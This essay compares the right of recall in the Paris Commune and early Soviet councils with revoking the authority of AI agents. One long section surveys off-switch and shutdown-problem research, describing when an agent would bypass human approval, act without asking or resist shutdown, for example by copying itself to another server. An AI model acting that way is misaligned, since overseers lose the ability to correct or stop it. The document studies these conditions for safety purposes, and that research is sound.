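# Recall Elections as a Model for Revoking the Authority of AI Agents, and the Soviet Record of Recall

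## Recall, soviets and AI agents in basic terms

Recall is the right of electors to remove a representative before the term of office ends. It is a notable part of the history of the soviets, the councils of deputies that workers, soldiers and peasants set up in revolutionary Russia. The Soviet state later took its name and formal structure from these councils. Weeks after taking power in 1917, Lenin declared that the people were "free to recall their representatives at any moment" (quoted by the philosopher Peter Hallward). Karl Marx had praised a similar arrangement in the Paris Commune of 1871.

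A related idea applies to AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools or accounts to act on someone's behalf with little step-by-step supervision. Anyone who gives such a system access to a bank account or a pile of job applications will probably want to be able to revoke that access. Both cases raise the question of whether being able to withdraw authority at any time is enough to keep it under the control of the people who gave it.

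### Recall and other ways of losing office

The Venice Commission's *Report on the Recall of Mayors and Local Elected Representatives* (2019) defines recall as voters deciding, by popular vote, whether to remove an elected official. The commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, counted more than 25 countries that allow recall, though voters in most of them rarely use it.

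Impeachment is a penalty for breaking the law, imposed by an assembly or a court. Recall in its pure form requires no offence, and voters may remove an official simply because they dislike the official's record. In a vote of no confidence, an assembly decides, as when a town council withdraws its support from the mayor. The vote can also have consequences for the councillors. In Spain, they must vote for a successor in the same motion. In Italian towns of more than 15,000 inhabitants, a council that votes out a directly elected mayor loses its own seats, and new elections are held for both.

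The political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane, whose typology appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, classify dismissal by a superior as hierarchical accountability. In a bureaucracy, superiors can remove subordinates, narrow their tasks or change their pay. Under a fixed term, authority lapses on a set date without anyone having to decide. This matters where people are busy, badly informed or afraid, because a representative who is subject only to recall stays in office if nobody acts.

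Revocation is the wider word, for the ending of any delegated authority, whether a person or an AI agent holds it. (The Venice Commission uses it more narrowly, for removal by another body, usually the one that conferred the mandate.)

How much recall matters also depends on what a representative is supposed to do. A delegate follows the instructions of the people who elected them. A trustee, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, follows their own understanding of the best thing to do. The eighteenth-century politician Edmund Burke is usually cited for the trustee view. He held that once Bristol elects a man, he is a member of Parliament and no longer "a member of Bristol".

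An imperative mandate legally obliges representatives to act as delegates. Most European constitutions reject such mandates. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE, 2016) described the mandate of national parliamentarians in its member states as free and irrevocable, so neither voters nor parties may give them binding orders.

Recall and the imperative mandate often occur together and are easily confused. An imperative mandate governs everything a deputy does, whereas recall takes effect only when enough voters invoke it. In principle, a country could let deputies vote as they please and still let voters remove them. But a deputy who could soon lose the seat has good reason to treat requests as orders. The Venice Commission accepts the distinction but doubts that it always holds. In 2017 it warned Moldova that a general right to recall members of parliament might, in some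 political circumstances, work as an imperative mandate.

The commission also limits the classic objection to recall to members of deliberative bodies, who should be able to change their minds in debate. The objection does not cover mayors, presidents and other executives. Most AI agents resemble executives in this respect, since their job is to carry out tasks rather than to deliberate.

### The soviet system

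Anweiler (1974), in *The Soviets*, the standard history of the movement up to 1921, gives three features of a council in this sense: it belongs to a dependent or oppressed part of society, its form is radical democracy, and it comes out of a revolution. He found no proof that the Russian founders copied any earlier model. The *Constitution (Fundamental Law) of the RSFSR* (Russian Socialist Federative Soviet Republic) set out the formal design later, in July 1918.

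People directly elected the lowest soviets, which were those of villages and cities. In cities, factories and army units put up candidates. Villages had one deputy for every 100 inhabitants and cities had one for every 1,000, and deputies served for three months. Soldiers and people who lived by their own labour could vote, but employers of hired labour, private traders, clergy and former policemen could not.

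Above this level all elections were indirect. A village soviet sent delegates to a congress for the rural district, the district congress sent delegates to the province, and the province sent them to the All-Russia Congress of Soviets. That congress elected a Central Executive Committee of up to 200 members, which appointed the government, called the Council of People's Commissars. Representation at the All-Russia Congress was also unequal, with one deputy per 25,000 electors for the cities and one per 125,000 inhabitants for the provinces.

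Under Article 78 of the *Constitution (Fundamental Law) of the RSFSR*, the electors who had sent a deputy to a soviet could recall that deputy at any time and hold a new election. For a villager, that deputy sat in the village soviet. Five further choices separated the villager's vote from the commissars in Moscow. Other people made those choices, and the villager had no personal right to undo them.

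Each soviet also elected an executive committee, a small standing body that ran its business between sessions. In a village it had at most five members. The committee normally decided when the full soviet met, but the soviet had to meet at least once a week in cities and twice a week in the countryside. Half of the deputies could demand an extra session. A congress's executive committee held supreme authority whenever the congress was not sitting, which was most of the year. Provincial and regional bodies could cancel the decisions of the soviets beneath them.

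Anweiler observes that the constitution does not reveal the role of the Communist Party, although by then the party held a political monopoly. Lenin's party, the Bolsheviks, took the name Communist in 1918 and had its own hierarchy of cells and committees alongside the soviets. Anweiler gives the example of Vyatka, where in September 1918 the soviet resolved that only Communists and members of a short-lived splinter group could sit in the soviets. Party cells in factories and army units were to draw up the lists of candidates, and where there was no cell, party committees had to approve the list. In the provincial congresses, the Communist share of delegates rose from 52 per cent to 90 per cent within that year.

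The arrangement lasted even though a new constitution in 1936 brought back universal suffrage and the election laws allowed several nominees for a seat. In practice, the organisations entitled to nominate generally registered only one, after negotiating with the party, according to the International Comparative Political Parties project, ICPP (1980). Time's *Soviet Union*, a magazine report on one of the later elections, described "interlocking hierarchies": the party's Politburo and Central Committee, which voters had not elected, and a Supreme Soviet of 1,500 deputies that met in full session for about 48 hours a year.

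The main dates, of which those up to 1921 follow Anweiler, are these:

- **1905.** Striking workers formed the first soviets in the summer, and the October strike produced the St Petersburg soviet.
- **1917.** Soviets reappeared with the February Revolution. In October the Bolsheviks took power, and a national congress of soviets transferred authority to the soviets across the country.
- **1918.** In January the Central Executive Committee dissolved the elected Constituent Assembly after a single session. In June it excluded two rival socialist parties, the Mensheviks and the right-wing Social Revolutionaries, from its own ranks and told local soviets to do the same. The constitution followed in July.
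- **1921.** The government put down a revolt of sailors at the Kronstadt naval base, whose battle cry was "Free Soviets".
- **1936.** The new constitution replaced the class franchise with universal suffrage.
- **1989–1991.** The soviets came free of party control, as the essay *Between the Hammer and the Anvil* recounts, and at the end of 1991 the Soviet Union itself ceased to exist.

### AI agents and their principals

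A language model on its own produces text in response to text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding software that feeds it information, such as incoming mail or the contents of a web page, and acts on its output by running code, filling in a form or calling another program. This software usually includes a memory. The agent runs in a loop in which the model generates a step, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model generates the next step. Nobody has to approve each step, which makes agents useful but also makes the question of control pressing.

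Giving an agent authority means getting other people and systems to treat its output as one's own. In the simplest case, an account, the agent receives a credential (a digital key or token), and the mail server or bank then accepts what it sends. A budget is the same kind of authority with a spending limit. An agent can also be given authority over people who never agreed to deal with it, as when an employer lets it reject job applicants or a welfare office lets it suspend benefits. In each case, the authority lies in what the bank or the welfare office will accept, so ending it requires them to stop accepting the agent's output.

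The principal is the person or organization on whose behalf the agent acts, such as a single user, a company or a public body. Other parties often have some control over the same agent, including the firm that runs the service and the developer of the underlying model, and each can stop something different. An agent may also hand part of its task to other agents, forming a delegation chain, so closing one account does not necessarily stop the work.

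Revoking an AI agent's authority can differ from recall in two ways. First, a user who shuts off a personal assistant acts alone and as its superior, which looks much more like dismissal than recall. Recall is a closer comparison when the principal is a group whose members must first agree, such as the citizens in whose name a public body acts. Second, electors can recall the deputies whose decisions they live under, but a job applicant rejected by an employer's agent has no standing to revoke the agent's authority, because the principal is the employer.

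When people talk of revoking an AI system's authority they may also have any of three acts in mind:

- **Ending one agent's permissions.** The principal cancels its credentials. The same model goes on running everywhere else.
- **Withdrawing a model from use.** The developer or a government takes the model out of service. Every agent that depends on it stops, including those whose principals had no complaint.
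- **Overriding a single decision.** Someone reverses the payment or puts the applicant back on the list. The agent keeps its authority and will make the next decision too.

Soviet law had counterparts for two of these. Recall under Article 78 ended one deputy's authority, and higher bodies could cancel a soviet's decision without removing its deputies. The closest match for withdrawing a model may be the rule in Latvia and Liechtenstein, which the Venice Commission mentions, that voters can recall the whole parliament. The comparison is imperfect because all the agents that run on one model are likely to share its faults, while members of a parliament each have their own.

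### The five steps of a revocation

Suppose a woman signs a power of attorney that lets her nephew manage her bank account, and she can revoke it whenever she likes. To get the account back, she first has to notice that something is wrong, which she will not do if the statements go to the nephew. Then she has to initiate the revocation, perhaps by finding a lawyer and a form, and decide to go through with it. Somebody has to carry it out, and this depends more on the bank than on the nephew, because the bank may go on honouring his signature until it is told about the revocation. Finally, she has to replace him, and if only he knows which bills fall due, she may put up with a good deal before she lets him go.

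Any revocation has five steps: noticing a reason, initiating, deciding, carrying out and replacing. When one person revokes one nephew's authority, initiating and deciding are nearly the same step. For an electorate they are separate, since a few people have to start the recall and many have to vote on it, and whoever controls the meeting hall or the printing press can keep it from reaching a vote.

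Authority is formally revocable if a rule says that it can end. It is effectively revocable if those entitled to end it can do so when they want to, and if it then stops being exercised. The authority the woman granted was formally revocable from the day she signed the document. Whether it was also effectively revocable depends on the postman, the bank and her own health, none of which the document covers. The words "at any time" only remove the need to wait for a term to end.

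An AI agent can fail the same test in its own ways. It may make thousands of payments before anyone reads the log. Cancelling one credential may leave another working. At the last step, a principal may end one agent's permissions and install another agent on the same model, and the replacement may have the same fault. Soviet electors faced a similar difficulty. Article 78 joined recall to a new election, and where party committees had to approve the candidates, electors who got through the first four steps would still have needed a replacement the party approved at the fifth.

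## Why a right of recall should restrain a delegate, in theory

### The argument in Marx and Lenin

The Paris Commune governed the city for a few weeks in the spring of 1871, and the case for recall that Lenin took over goes back to a pamphlet about it. Marx, in *The Civil War in France*, described councillors whom the voters could remove, and policemen, judges and officials who held their posts on the same condition. Everyone from the councillors down worked for a workman's wage. The Commune also had a plan for the rest of France, which it had no time to develop. District assemblies would send delegates to Paris, each of them revocable at any time and under an imperative mandate. So the part of the model that most resembles the later pyramid of soviets was a sketch that nobody had tried. (Marx's English text calls the Paris councillors "revocable at short terms", which might mean little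 more than frequent elections. Lenin's quotation of the sentence has "at any time".)

Marx argued for recall by comparing voters to employers. Employers usually pick suitable people, he wrote, and when they make a mistake they "redress it promptly". He thought universal suffrage should let the people do the same. Under parliaments, it only let them decide every three or six years which member of the ruling class would misrepresent them.

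In *The State and Revolution*, which he wrote in 1917 before taking power, Lenin called for all officials to be subject to recall. He argued that they would be easy to replace because capitalism had reduced most government work to registration, filing and checking, which any literate person could do for ordinary wages. If he was right, electors lose little by dismissing an official.

Lenin argued for the right of recall in a speech to the soviets' Central Executive Committee four weeks after the Bolsheviks took power. The speech, *Report on the Right of Recall* (Lenin, 1917), given on 21 November (4 December in the Western calendar), called recall "the right of actual control". Lenin said that voters in parliamentary countries could install people who then oppressed them, and could do nothing about it until the next election. He argued that the last change of ruling party in Russia had taken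 a revolution, but that with a right of recall "a simple vote would have sufficed". This is doubtful, because nobody had elected the government that the Bolsheviks overthrew, so it had no electors to recall it.

His other, better example is the Social Revolutionary party, which split before the elections to the Constituent Assembly but after the lists of candidates had come out. Peasants who voted for it were voting for a party that no longer existed. They had a good reason to choose again even if none of the deputies had done anything wrong.

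Taken apart, the argument runs like this:

1. People with delegated power sometimes use it against those who gave it to them, and an election every few years cannot stop them in between.
2. The electors can tell when this is happening.
3. When they can tell, enough of them will act, and their decision will soon take effect.
4. Someone better is available for the post.
5. A delegate who expects all this will behave well from the start.

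Marx and Lenin argue at length that parliaments misrepresent the people, and Lenin gives a reason to think replacements are easy to find. But their claim that electors will notice a bad delegate and act on it rests almost entirely on a comparison with an employer firing an employee. Marx used this example even though he thought nothing more foreign to the Commune than appointment from above. The comparison is weak because an employer is one person or firm that sees the work, bears the loss from mistakes and can dismiss the employee the same day, whereas a thousand electors see little of what their deputy does, share the damage and have to call a meeting.

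Lenin saw part of the difficulty. In *Draft Decree On The Right Of Recall* (1918), written two days before the speech, he held that no assembly is truly democratic unless its electors' right of recall is "accepted and exercised". He added that calling a new election should not be left only to the body facing it, since its members will want to keep their seats. But his draft gave that decision to the local soviets rather than the voters, so the voters depended on a third party to exercise their right.

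### How much harm a right of recall prevents

Economists call this a principal-agent problem: one party acts for another, with different interests and usually with better information. The value of recall in such a relationship depends on a few quantities. Suppose a deputy does harm *h* each month. A recall takes *r* months, and the term has *m* months left to run. Let *q* be the chance that a warranted recall, one the electors would want if they knew the facts, actually succeeds. The expected harm is then

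L = h[q·r + (1 − q)·m]

The electors put up with the deputy for *r* months with probability *q*, and otherwise until the term ends. Suppose a recall takes two months and the term has twelve months left. If *q* is 0.9, the electors can expect 3 months of harm. If *q* is 0.02, they can expect 11.8 months, which is hardly better than the 12 they would expect with no right of recall.

Compared with waiting for the end of the term, recall prevents *h·q·(m − r)* of harm. A law that allows recall "at any time" lets electors start early, and a simple procedure shortens *r*. Neither helps much when *q* is small. At *q* = 0.02, cutting the procedure from two months to nothing would prevent about one more day of harm. A legal text does not determine *q*, which depends on whether electors hear what their deputy has done, whether anyone dares to call the meeting and whether the authorities respect the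 vote. These chances multiply. If noticing, initiating, deciding on and carrying out a recall each succeed four times in five, *q* is only about 0.41, and the expected harm is 7.9 months.

Short terms are an alternative to recall. Deputies under the 1918 constitution served for three months, which would limit the harm to three months even if nobody were ever recalled. A year-long term would need a very reliable recall to achieve the same result. Short terms work only if voters can remove the deputy at the next election, which they could not do if there were only one approved candidate.

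The formula also assumes that the successor is harmless. If the same party committee picks the next deputy and he behaves the same way, recall prevents no harm, however high *q* is. The formula leaves out the harm from unwarranted recalls too, which most of the objections are about.

A right of recall can also restrain deputies without being used. Suppose a deputy values the rest of his term at 100, measured in the same units as a bribe. If he thinks he has a 0.9 probability of losing his seat for misconduct, he will refuse any bribe worth less than 90. If he thinks the probability is 0.02, he will take any bribe worth more than 2. His choice depends on the probability he believes in, so one well-publicised recall could deter many deputies who never face one.

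The workman's wage makes a post less worth fighting for, so an official who has lost a vote may go more quietly. But it also gives him less to lose from recall. If low pay reduces the value of the post from 100 to 30, even a 0.9 chance of recall deters only bribes below 27.

Because recall can work by deterrence, its effect is hard to judge from the number of recalls. Electors might remove hardly anyone because the threat keeps deputies honest, or because the right is useless. The Soviet counts later in this report therefore need other evidence alongside them.

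### Objections to recall

The classic objection to recall, based on Burke's idea of the representative as a trustee, is that debate is pointless if electors can remove a member for changing his mind. One reply is that the member can still vote as he likes and explain himself afterwards, and electors who trust his judgment can forgive a vote they disliked. Marx could not give this reply because he also wanted binding instructions. He replied instead that the Commune was "a working, not a parliamentary body" that carried out its own decisions. Its members were therefore partly executives, and the objection does not apply to executives.

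Recall may also make delegates short-sighted. Closing an unsafe mine ends the miners' wages at once but saves lives over many years, so a deputy who could lose his seat next month has a reason to keep it open. A deputy with a fixed term faces that pressure only as an election approaches. A law can protect deputies by forbidding recall in their first months or by allowing only one attempt per term, but either rule also helps bad deputies by making recall slower or less likely to succeed. Lenin told the committee that there was nothing to fear from re-election given "a high level of mass consciousness", but this assumes that the electors judge well, which is the point in dispute.

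An organised minority can also capture the recall process if few people attend the meetings. An essay on the left-wing site ZNetwork argues against systems of local assemblies that elect recallable delegates to higher councils, and gives attendance figures. The neighbourhood meetings on the city budget in Porto Alegre, Brazil, drew about 8 per cent of the population at their peak. New England town meetings open to all voters average between 2 and 20 per cent. In Venezuela under Hugo Chávez, no more than 36 per cent of people ever took part in a neighbourhood assembly. At Porto Alegre's rate, 80 people would attend in a district of 1,000 electors, and 41 of them could remove a deputy even if the other 959 electors had no complaint.

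The usual defence against recall by a minority is a threshold. The decree that the Central Executive Committee eventually adopted in 1917 obliged, or at least empowered, soviets to call an election when more than half of the electorate demanded one. Forty-one activists could not meet that condition, but a large and justified movement might also fail to if most people stay at home. Any threshold that protects good deputies from a minority will therefore also protect some bad deputies whom the majority wants to remove.

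People stay at home because acting is more trouble than it is worth to each of them. Suppose a bad deputy costs each of 1,000 electors ten roubles a month. A successful recall that saves ten months is worth 100 roubles to each elector and 100,000 to all of them. But if one more person at the meeting raises the chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point, going is worth only ten kopecks to that person, less than an evening at home. Finding out what the deputy has done takes even more effort. The ZNetwork essay notes that California's legislature passed about 1,200 laws in 2022, and argues that local assemblies would have neither the time nor the energy to review higher councils' work on that scale.

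Electors can avoid this problem by leaving the watching to an organisation such as a newspaper, a union or a party, which spreads the effort over many deputies. Recall probably has to work this way in any large electorate, but it gives the organisation a good deal of control over who faces recall. In Rojava, the Kurdish-led region of northern Syria, local communes were supposed to be the basis of all power. According to studies and interviews cited in the essay, however, the party and the military made the decisions, and the communes handed out bread and gas cylinders. The essay acknowledges that Rojava was at war for much of the time, so the communes' failure to hold power may owe more to the war than to the design.

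### When an agent has reason to accept removal

All of this assumes that a delegate who has lost the vote will leave. The state normally makes a recalled deputy leave, but an AI agent with access to computer systems might be able to interfere with its own shutdown, for instance by copying itself to another server. Researchers have therefore asked what would give it a reason not to.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the best-known answer. In its model, a robot can take one action, which is worth *U* to a human, where *U* may be negative. The robot's objective is to do what is good for the human, but it has only a probability distribution over the possible values of *U*. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

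A robot that does not wait for the human's decision can expect at most max(E[U], 0), the larger of zero and the average value of acting. If it waits, a human who judges correctly will allow the action when *U* is positive and stop it otherwise, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. This is never smaller, and it is strictly larger whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, which gives the robot a reason of its own to leave the off switch alone.

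Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, illustrates this with an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything between −40 and 60. Booking straight away is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60 per cent chance that Alice approves, and in those cases the hotel is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If Rob is more confident that Alice would want the hotel, with values between −10 and 90, booking is worth 40 and asking 40.5. Rob still has a reason to ask, but the gain from asking falls from 8 to 0.5.

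A little human error is enough to remove an advantage this small. If Alice gives the wrong answer at random a fraction *e* of the time, asking is worth 18 − 26*e* in the first case and 40.5 − 41*e* in the second.

| Rob's range for the value of the hotel | Value of booking at once | Value of asking if Alice never errs | Error rate above which asking is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
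| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |

Neth points out that Rob may also mishear Alice's yes as a no, which affects the calculation in the same way as a mistake by Alice.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues knew that their result depended on the human's judgment. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which had better not offer the toddler a big red off switch. They also showed that a robot with no uncertainty at all about *U* will defer only to a human who never errs. For a human who errs mostly when little is at stake, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, derived an exact limit. If the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it waits only as long as

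|μ| ≤ σ²/2β

where β measures how irrational the human is. With σ and β both at 1, the robot waits only if it expects the action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5. Doubling its uncertainty widens the range to between −2 and 2, and doubling the human's irrationality halves it. Other versions of the game point the same way. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reduced the robot's choice to five statistics for any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) found that a robot facing a fallible human has to be uncertain if it is to defer.

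Human errors may also be most common in the cases where people most need to decide well. Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, argues that people who use AI advice mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and so ignore the advice most often when it would help them most. He concludes that decision-makers who know this about themselves should commit in advance to follow the AI. That conclusion goes far beyond the off-switch game and would leave very little human oversight. But if he is right about the errors, an average error rate understates the problem in those cases.

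A political party can resemble the confident robot. If it is sure what the workers need, and doubts that the workers themselves know it, it has a high |μ|, a low σ and a high estimate of β. In the model, such an agent does not wait for the vote, even if it sincerely wants what is best for the voters. Lenin's remark about mass consciousness similarly made the harmlessness of re-election depend on the electors' judgment. Real parties also want power for themselves, which the game leaves out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot wants only what the human wants and is unsure what that is, whereas in ordinary principal-agent models a company and its employee want different things from the outset.

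### Private information and several agents

A robot may also have reason to bypass a human who makes no mistakes at all. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let each side know something the other does not. In their main example a human wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the assistant knows whether the code for the job is old or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs, while not running it is worth 0:

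| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human says no on version 1.0, where the average payoff from running the code is −1, and yes on version 2.0, where it is +2. The average over all four cases is then 1. The assistant can raise this to 7/4 by running old code without asking and asking only about modern code. The human's answers stay the same, and the whole gain comes from old code running on version 1.0, where she would have said no. She loses control over half of the cases even though both sides want the same thing and she reasons perfectly.

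Giving the human more information can make the assistant defer to her less, unless she knows everything the assistant knows, in which case it can always defer without loss. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always asks a human who can see only the first digit. Once she can see the full number, the best plan is for the assistant to run one of the two types of code without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but she makes fewer of the decisions. Garber and colleagues found a similar effect with communication. An assistant that can report everything it has observed can always defer, but widening the channel slightly, without allowing a full report, sometimes reduces deference.

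Delegates of every kind know things their principals do not. Publishing more about a deputy's work should help electors notice misconduct, but it does not follow that an AI agent will consult people more often when they are better informed.

An agent that would wait for human approval on its own may act without it when there are other agents. Agrawal and colleagues illustrate this with two advertising campaigns, each with its own AI agent, and one marketing manager who can stop both. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60. An agent on its own would wait for the manager, because it expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching. With two agents, each risks the manager running only the other campaign if it waits, so both launch without asking. They then expect −0.10 and 0.10, compared with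 about 0.4 each if both had waited.

When the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values, agents that would each wait alone also wait together. If the combination adds even a small constant to that sum, they may not. So testing each agent in a delegation chain separately may not show how the chain will behave. However, the agents in the model choose at the same time without communicating, and real agents often can communicate.

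### Agents with a settled goal

In the off-switch game, an agent has a reason to accept removal only if it is uncertain about its goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that an agent with more uncertainty than the evidence justifies is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. The human's decision also has to be worth learning. If the agent can find out what people want in some other way, it may do better to disable the switch, find out and then decide for itself. Neth adds that some agents would not value the information at all. An agent may avoid evidence that could mislead it if it gives special weight to the worst outcome or is not certain it will revise its beliefs correctly.

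*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) raises the more basic objection that the game assumes an agent that already tries to serve a human's interests, which nobody knows how to build reliably. (Corrigibility is an agent's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down.) The paper instead proposes a way to modify any goal so that the agent accepts being shut down. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the opposite case, an agent that treats its goal as settled and for which a human override carries no useful information and is only an obstacle.

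*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) examines how such an agent would behave. The agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it or try to get it pressed. Each choice changes only the probability of shutdown. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent has consistent preferences, plans ahead and does not mind interfering with the button as such. Under these assumptions, his first theorem shows that an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will reliably try to prevent the pressing, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause it. The second theorem suggests that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have one preference or the other. The third shows that patient agents will accept a loss now to control the button later, and that more patient agents will accept larger losses.

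The third theorem complicates the worry about short-sighted deputies. Electors want a delegate who thinks about the distant future, but such a delegate also has the most to gain from staying in office.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts the first theorem but denies that it shows much about agents that people have asked to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would prefer to eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. A request to shut down is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, so the agent should expect less from carrying on. An agent that cares about human wishes will also see a difference between ignoring a request and never having received one. Thornley's theorem needs an agent that is indifferent to whether it has been asked, and Thorstad thinks that anyone who predicts catastrophe has to argue that agents will be indifferent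 in this way.

This reply seems right about catastrophes, which are Thorstad's subject, but it is weaker for ordinary revocations. Someone who cancels an agent's access to a mailbox because she has changed her mind is not warning the agent of disaster, so her request gives it much less reason to revise its expectations. The rest of its reason to comply has to come from respect for her wishes.

Another approach is to train agents not to care how long they run. Carissa Cullen and colleagues did this with agents that collect coins on a small grid, where a button can lengthen the game. The agents learned to collect coins efficiently in whatever time they had, while choosing more or less at random between a short game and a long one. Thorstad objects that if pressing the button extends a game from two steps to five, such an agent keeps choosing at random even when the longer game offers vastly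 more coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Marx's workman's wage had a similar purpose in that it gave officials less reason to cling to their posts, but it presumably also led some able people to work elsewhere.

Other recent proposals build acceptance of shutdown directly into the agent's preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds a shutdown instruction to the human's message and requires the agent's preferences about shutdown and about the task to be independent of each other. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Aran Nayebi ranks an agent's aims in strict order of priority, which removes the need for uncertainty about human preferences. He proves that an agent with the right ranking accepts correction, at least for a single decision.

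Nayebi also proves that accepting correction and doing good are logically independent. An agent can leave its off switch working and still do harm as long as nobody presses it. In terms of the harm formula, an obedient agent makes a revocation more likely to succeed once someone has decided on it, but a person still has to notice the harm and make that decision. *The Oversight Game* (2025) addresses this problem by treating human attention as limited and examining when an agent should act on its own and when a person should step in to check.

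## Recall and re-election in the soviets from 1917 to 1921

The period from February 1917 to the summer of 1918 offers the best evidence in the Soviet record of how often warranted recalls succeed. It was the only time before 1989 when rival parties competed openly for seats in the soviets, so electors who were tired of a deputy had someone else to choose.

### Changing deputies in 1917

Recall and re-election are hard to tell apart in 1917 because no national law yet fixed the terms of soviet deputies. Unlike a recall, a re-election refills all of a factory's or committee's seats, whether or not anyone has complained about the people holding them. The Russian historian Shubin (2019) records in *From the Power of the Soviets to the Power of the Party* that the Petrograd soviet's leaders dropped the principle of recall in June 1918, so the city's workers must have had that right before then.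 But the dated results that historians cite from 1917 are mostly re-elections.

In September, for example, workers at the Kiev arsenal elected twelve deputies to the soviet, all Bolsheviks, and rejected every Menshevik candidate. Trotsky, who had helped lead the October takeover, tells this story in *The History of the Russian Revolution*, quoting the local Bolshevik newspaper. Neither he nor the paper was likely to give much space to factories that voted the other way, though Trotsky admits that the party lost ground in some places in August. He describes a country where some election or other took place every day.

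The Bolsheviks were the smallest of the three main socialist parties until August. Late that month General Kornilov tried to march on Petrograd, and the Bolsheviks won much credit for helping to stop him. In Moscow's borough council elections, the Social Revolutionaries fell from about 375,000 votes in June to 54,000 in September, while the Bolsheviks rose from 75,000 to 198,000.

The soviets moved the same way. On 31 August the Petrograd soviet passed a Bolshevik motion of no confidence in the Provisional Government, which had ruled since February, by 279 votes to 115 with 51 abstentions. The soviet's Menshevik and Social Revolutionary leaders resigned, but they called a second vote for 9 September because so few deputies had attended the first. Attendance more than doubled, and the Bolshevik share fell from 63 per cent to 52, which was still a majority. In Moscow a re-election on 19 September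 gave the Bolsheviks 32 of the 60 seats on the workers' executive committee. (Dates up to the October takeover follow the old Russian calendar, 13 days behind the Western one. Later dates are Western.)

These votes overstate what electors achieved by replacing deputies, because sitting deputies also changed their minds. In early October a congress of soviets from the Moscow region voted by 159 to 132 against transferring power to the soviets. Three days later the Bolsheviks won a vote at the same congress by 116 to 97. Deputies whose factories might soon vote again had good reason to follow the mood there, so the threat of recall may explain some of the shift, though Kornilov's march would presumably have changed some minds anyway.

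Electors had much less influence on the higher bodies, because other deputies chose their members. Anweiler reports that the army's top soldiers' committees had gone months without re-election and that the earlier majority still mostly controlled them. The Bolsheviks bypassed these committees by having lower ones call improvised soldiers' meetings, which elected their own delegates to the national congress.

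That congress was late. In June the soviets had agreed to hold one every three months, but the Mensheviks and Social Revolutionaries on the Central Executive Committee put off calling the next, partly because they feared it would vote for soviet power. They finally set it for 20 October, then moved it to the 25th. A month later Lenin argued that elected bodies should not control their own re-election, and the committee's delay was a recent example of one doing so.

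By October the Bolsheviks held most workers' soviets in the industrial cities and most soldiers' soviets in the garrison towns. Their rivals still led the soviets in Nizhny Novgorod, Tula, Rostov and many other cities, and the Social Revolutionaries dominated the peasant soviets. So frequent elections shifted power considerably in about two months, mainly where people voted directly and several parties were free to campaign.

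The Bolsheviks supported the soviets more when they held more of the seats. At a party congress in the summer of 1917, while their rivals controlled the main soviets, they dropped the slogan "All power to the soviets". They brought it back in September, after winning majorities in the Petrograd and Moscow soviets. Trotsky, as quoted by Anweiler, said it now meant "all power to the Bolshevik soviets".

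### The decree of November 1917

The Bolsheviks' first law on recall was aimed at bodies they did not control. Voting for the Constituent Assembly, which was to give Russia a constitution, began on 25 November, less than three weeks after they took power. The Bolsheviks won 23.9 per cent of the vote and 168 seats, while the Russian Social Revolutionaries won 299 seats and the Ukrainian Social Revolutionaries 81. Lenin had wanted to postpone the election, but most of his party's Central Committee thought this would be too unpopular. According to Anweiler, the recall decree followed disappointing early returns.

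Lenin's draft, written on 2 December, allowed the soviets in any electoral district to call and schedule new elections to city councils, zemstvos (rural councils) and every other representative body, "not excluding the Constituent Assembly". The Central Executive Committee accepted the principle, with two members against and one abstaining, and sent the text to a smaller committee that included Left Social Revolutionaries, the wing that had broken with its party and sided with the Bolsheviks.

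This committee moved the power to call elections from individual soviets to congresses of soviets, and it let a soviet call one only when more than half of the district's electorate demanded it. The full committee unanimously adopted the amended text, which appeared on 6 December as the Central Executive Committee's *Decree on the Right to Call for Re-Elections* (1917).

The decree therefore provided two routes to a new election, and the electors' route was much harder. Only about half of the qualified voters had turned out for Moscow's borough elections in September, even with every party campaigning. A petition from more than half of the electorate would have needed signatures from nearly everyone who normally voted, including those who had voted for the deputy. A congress of soviets needed only a majority of its delegates.

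According to the editorial notes in Lenin's collected works, several peasant and army congresses used the decree to recall members of the Constituent Assembly. The recalled deputies were Mensheviks, right-wing Social Revolutionaries such as Avksentyev and Gots, and liberal Constitutional Democrats, including their leader, Pavel Milyukov. All three groups opposed the Bolsheviks.

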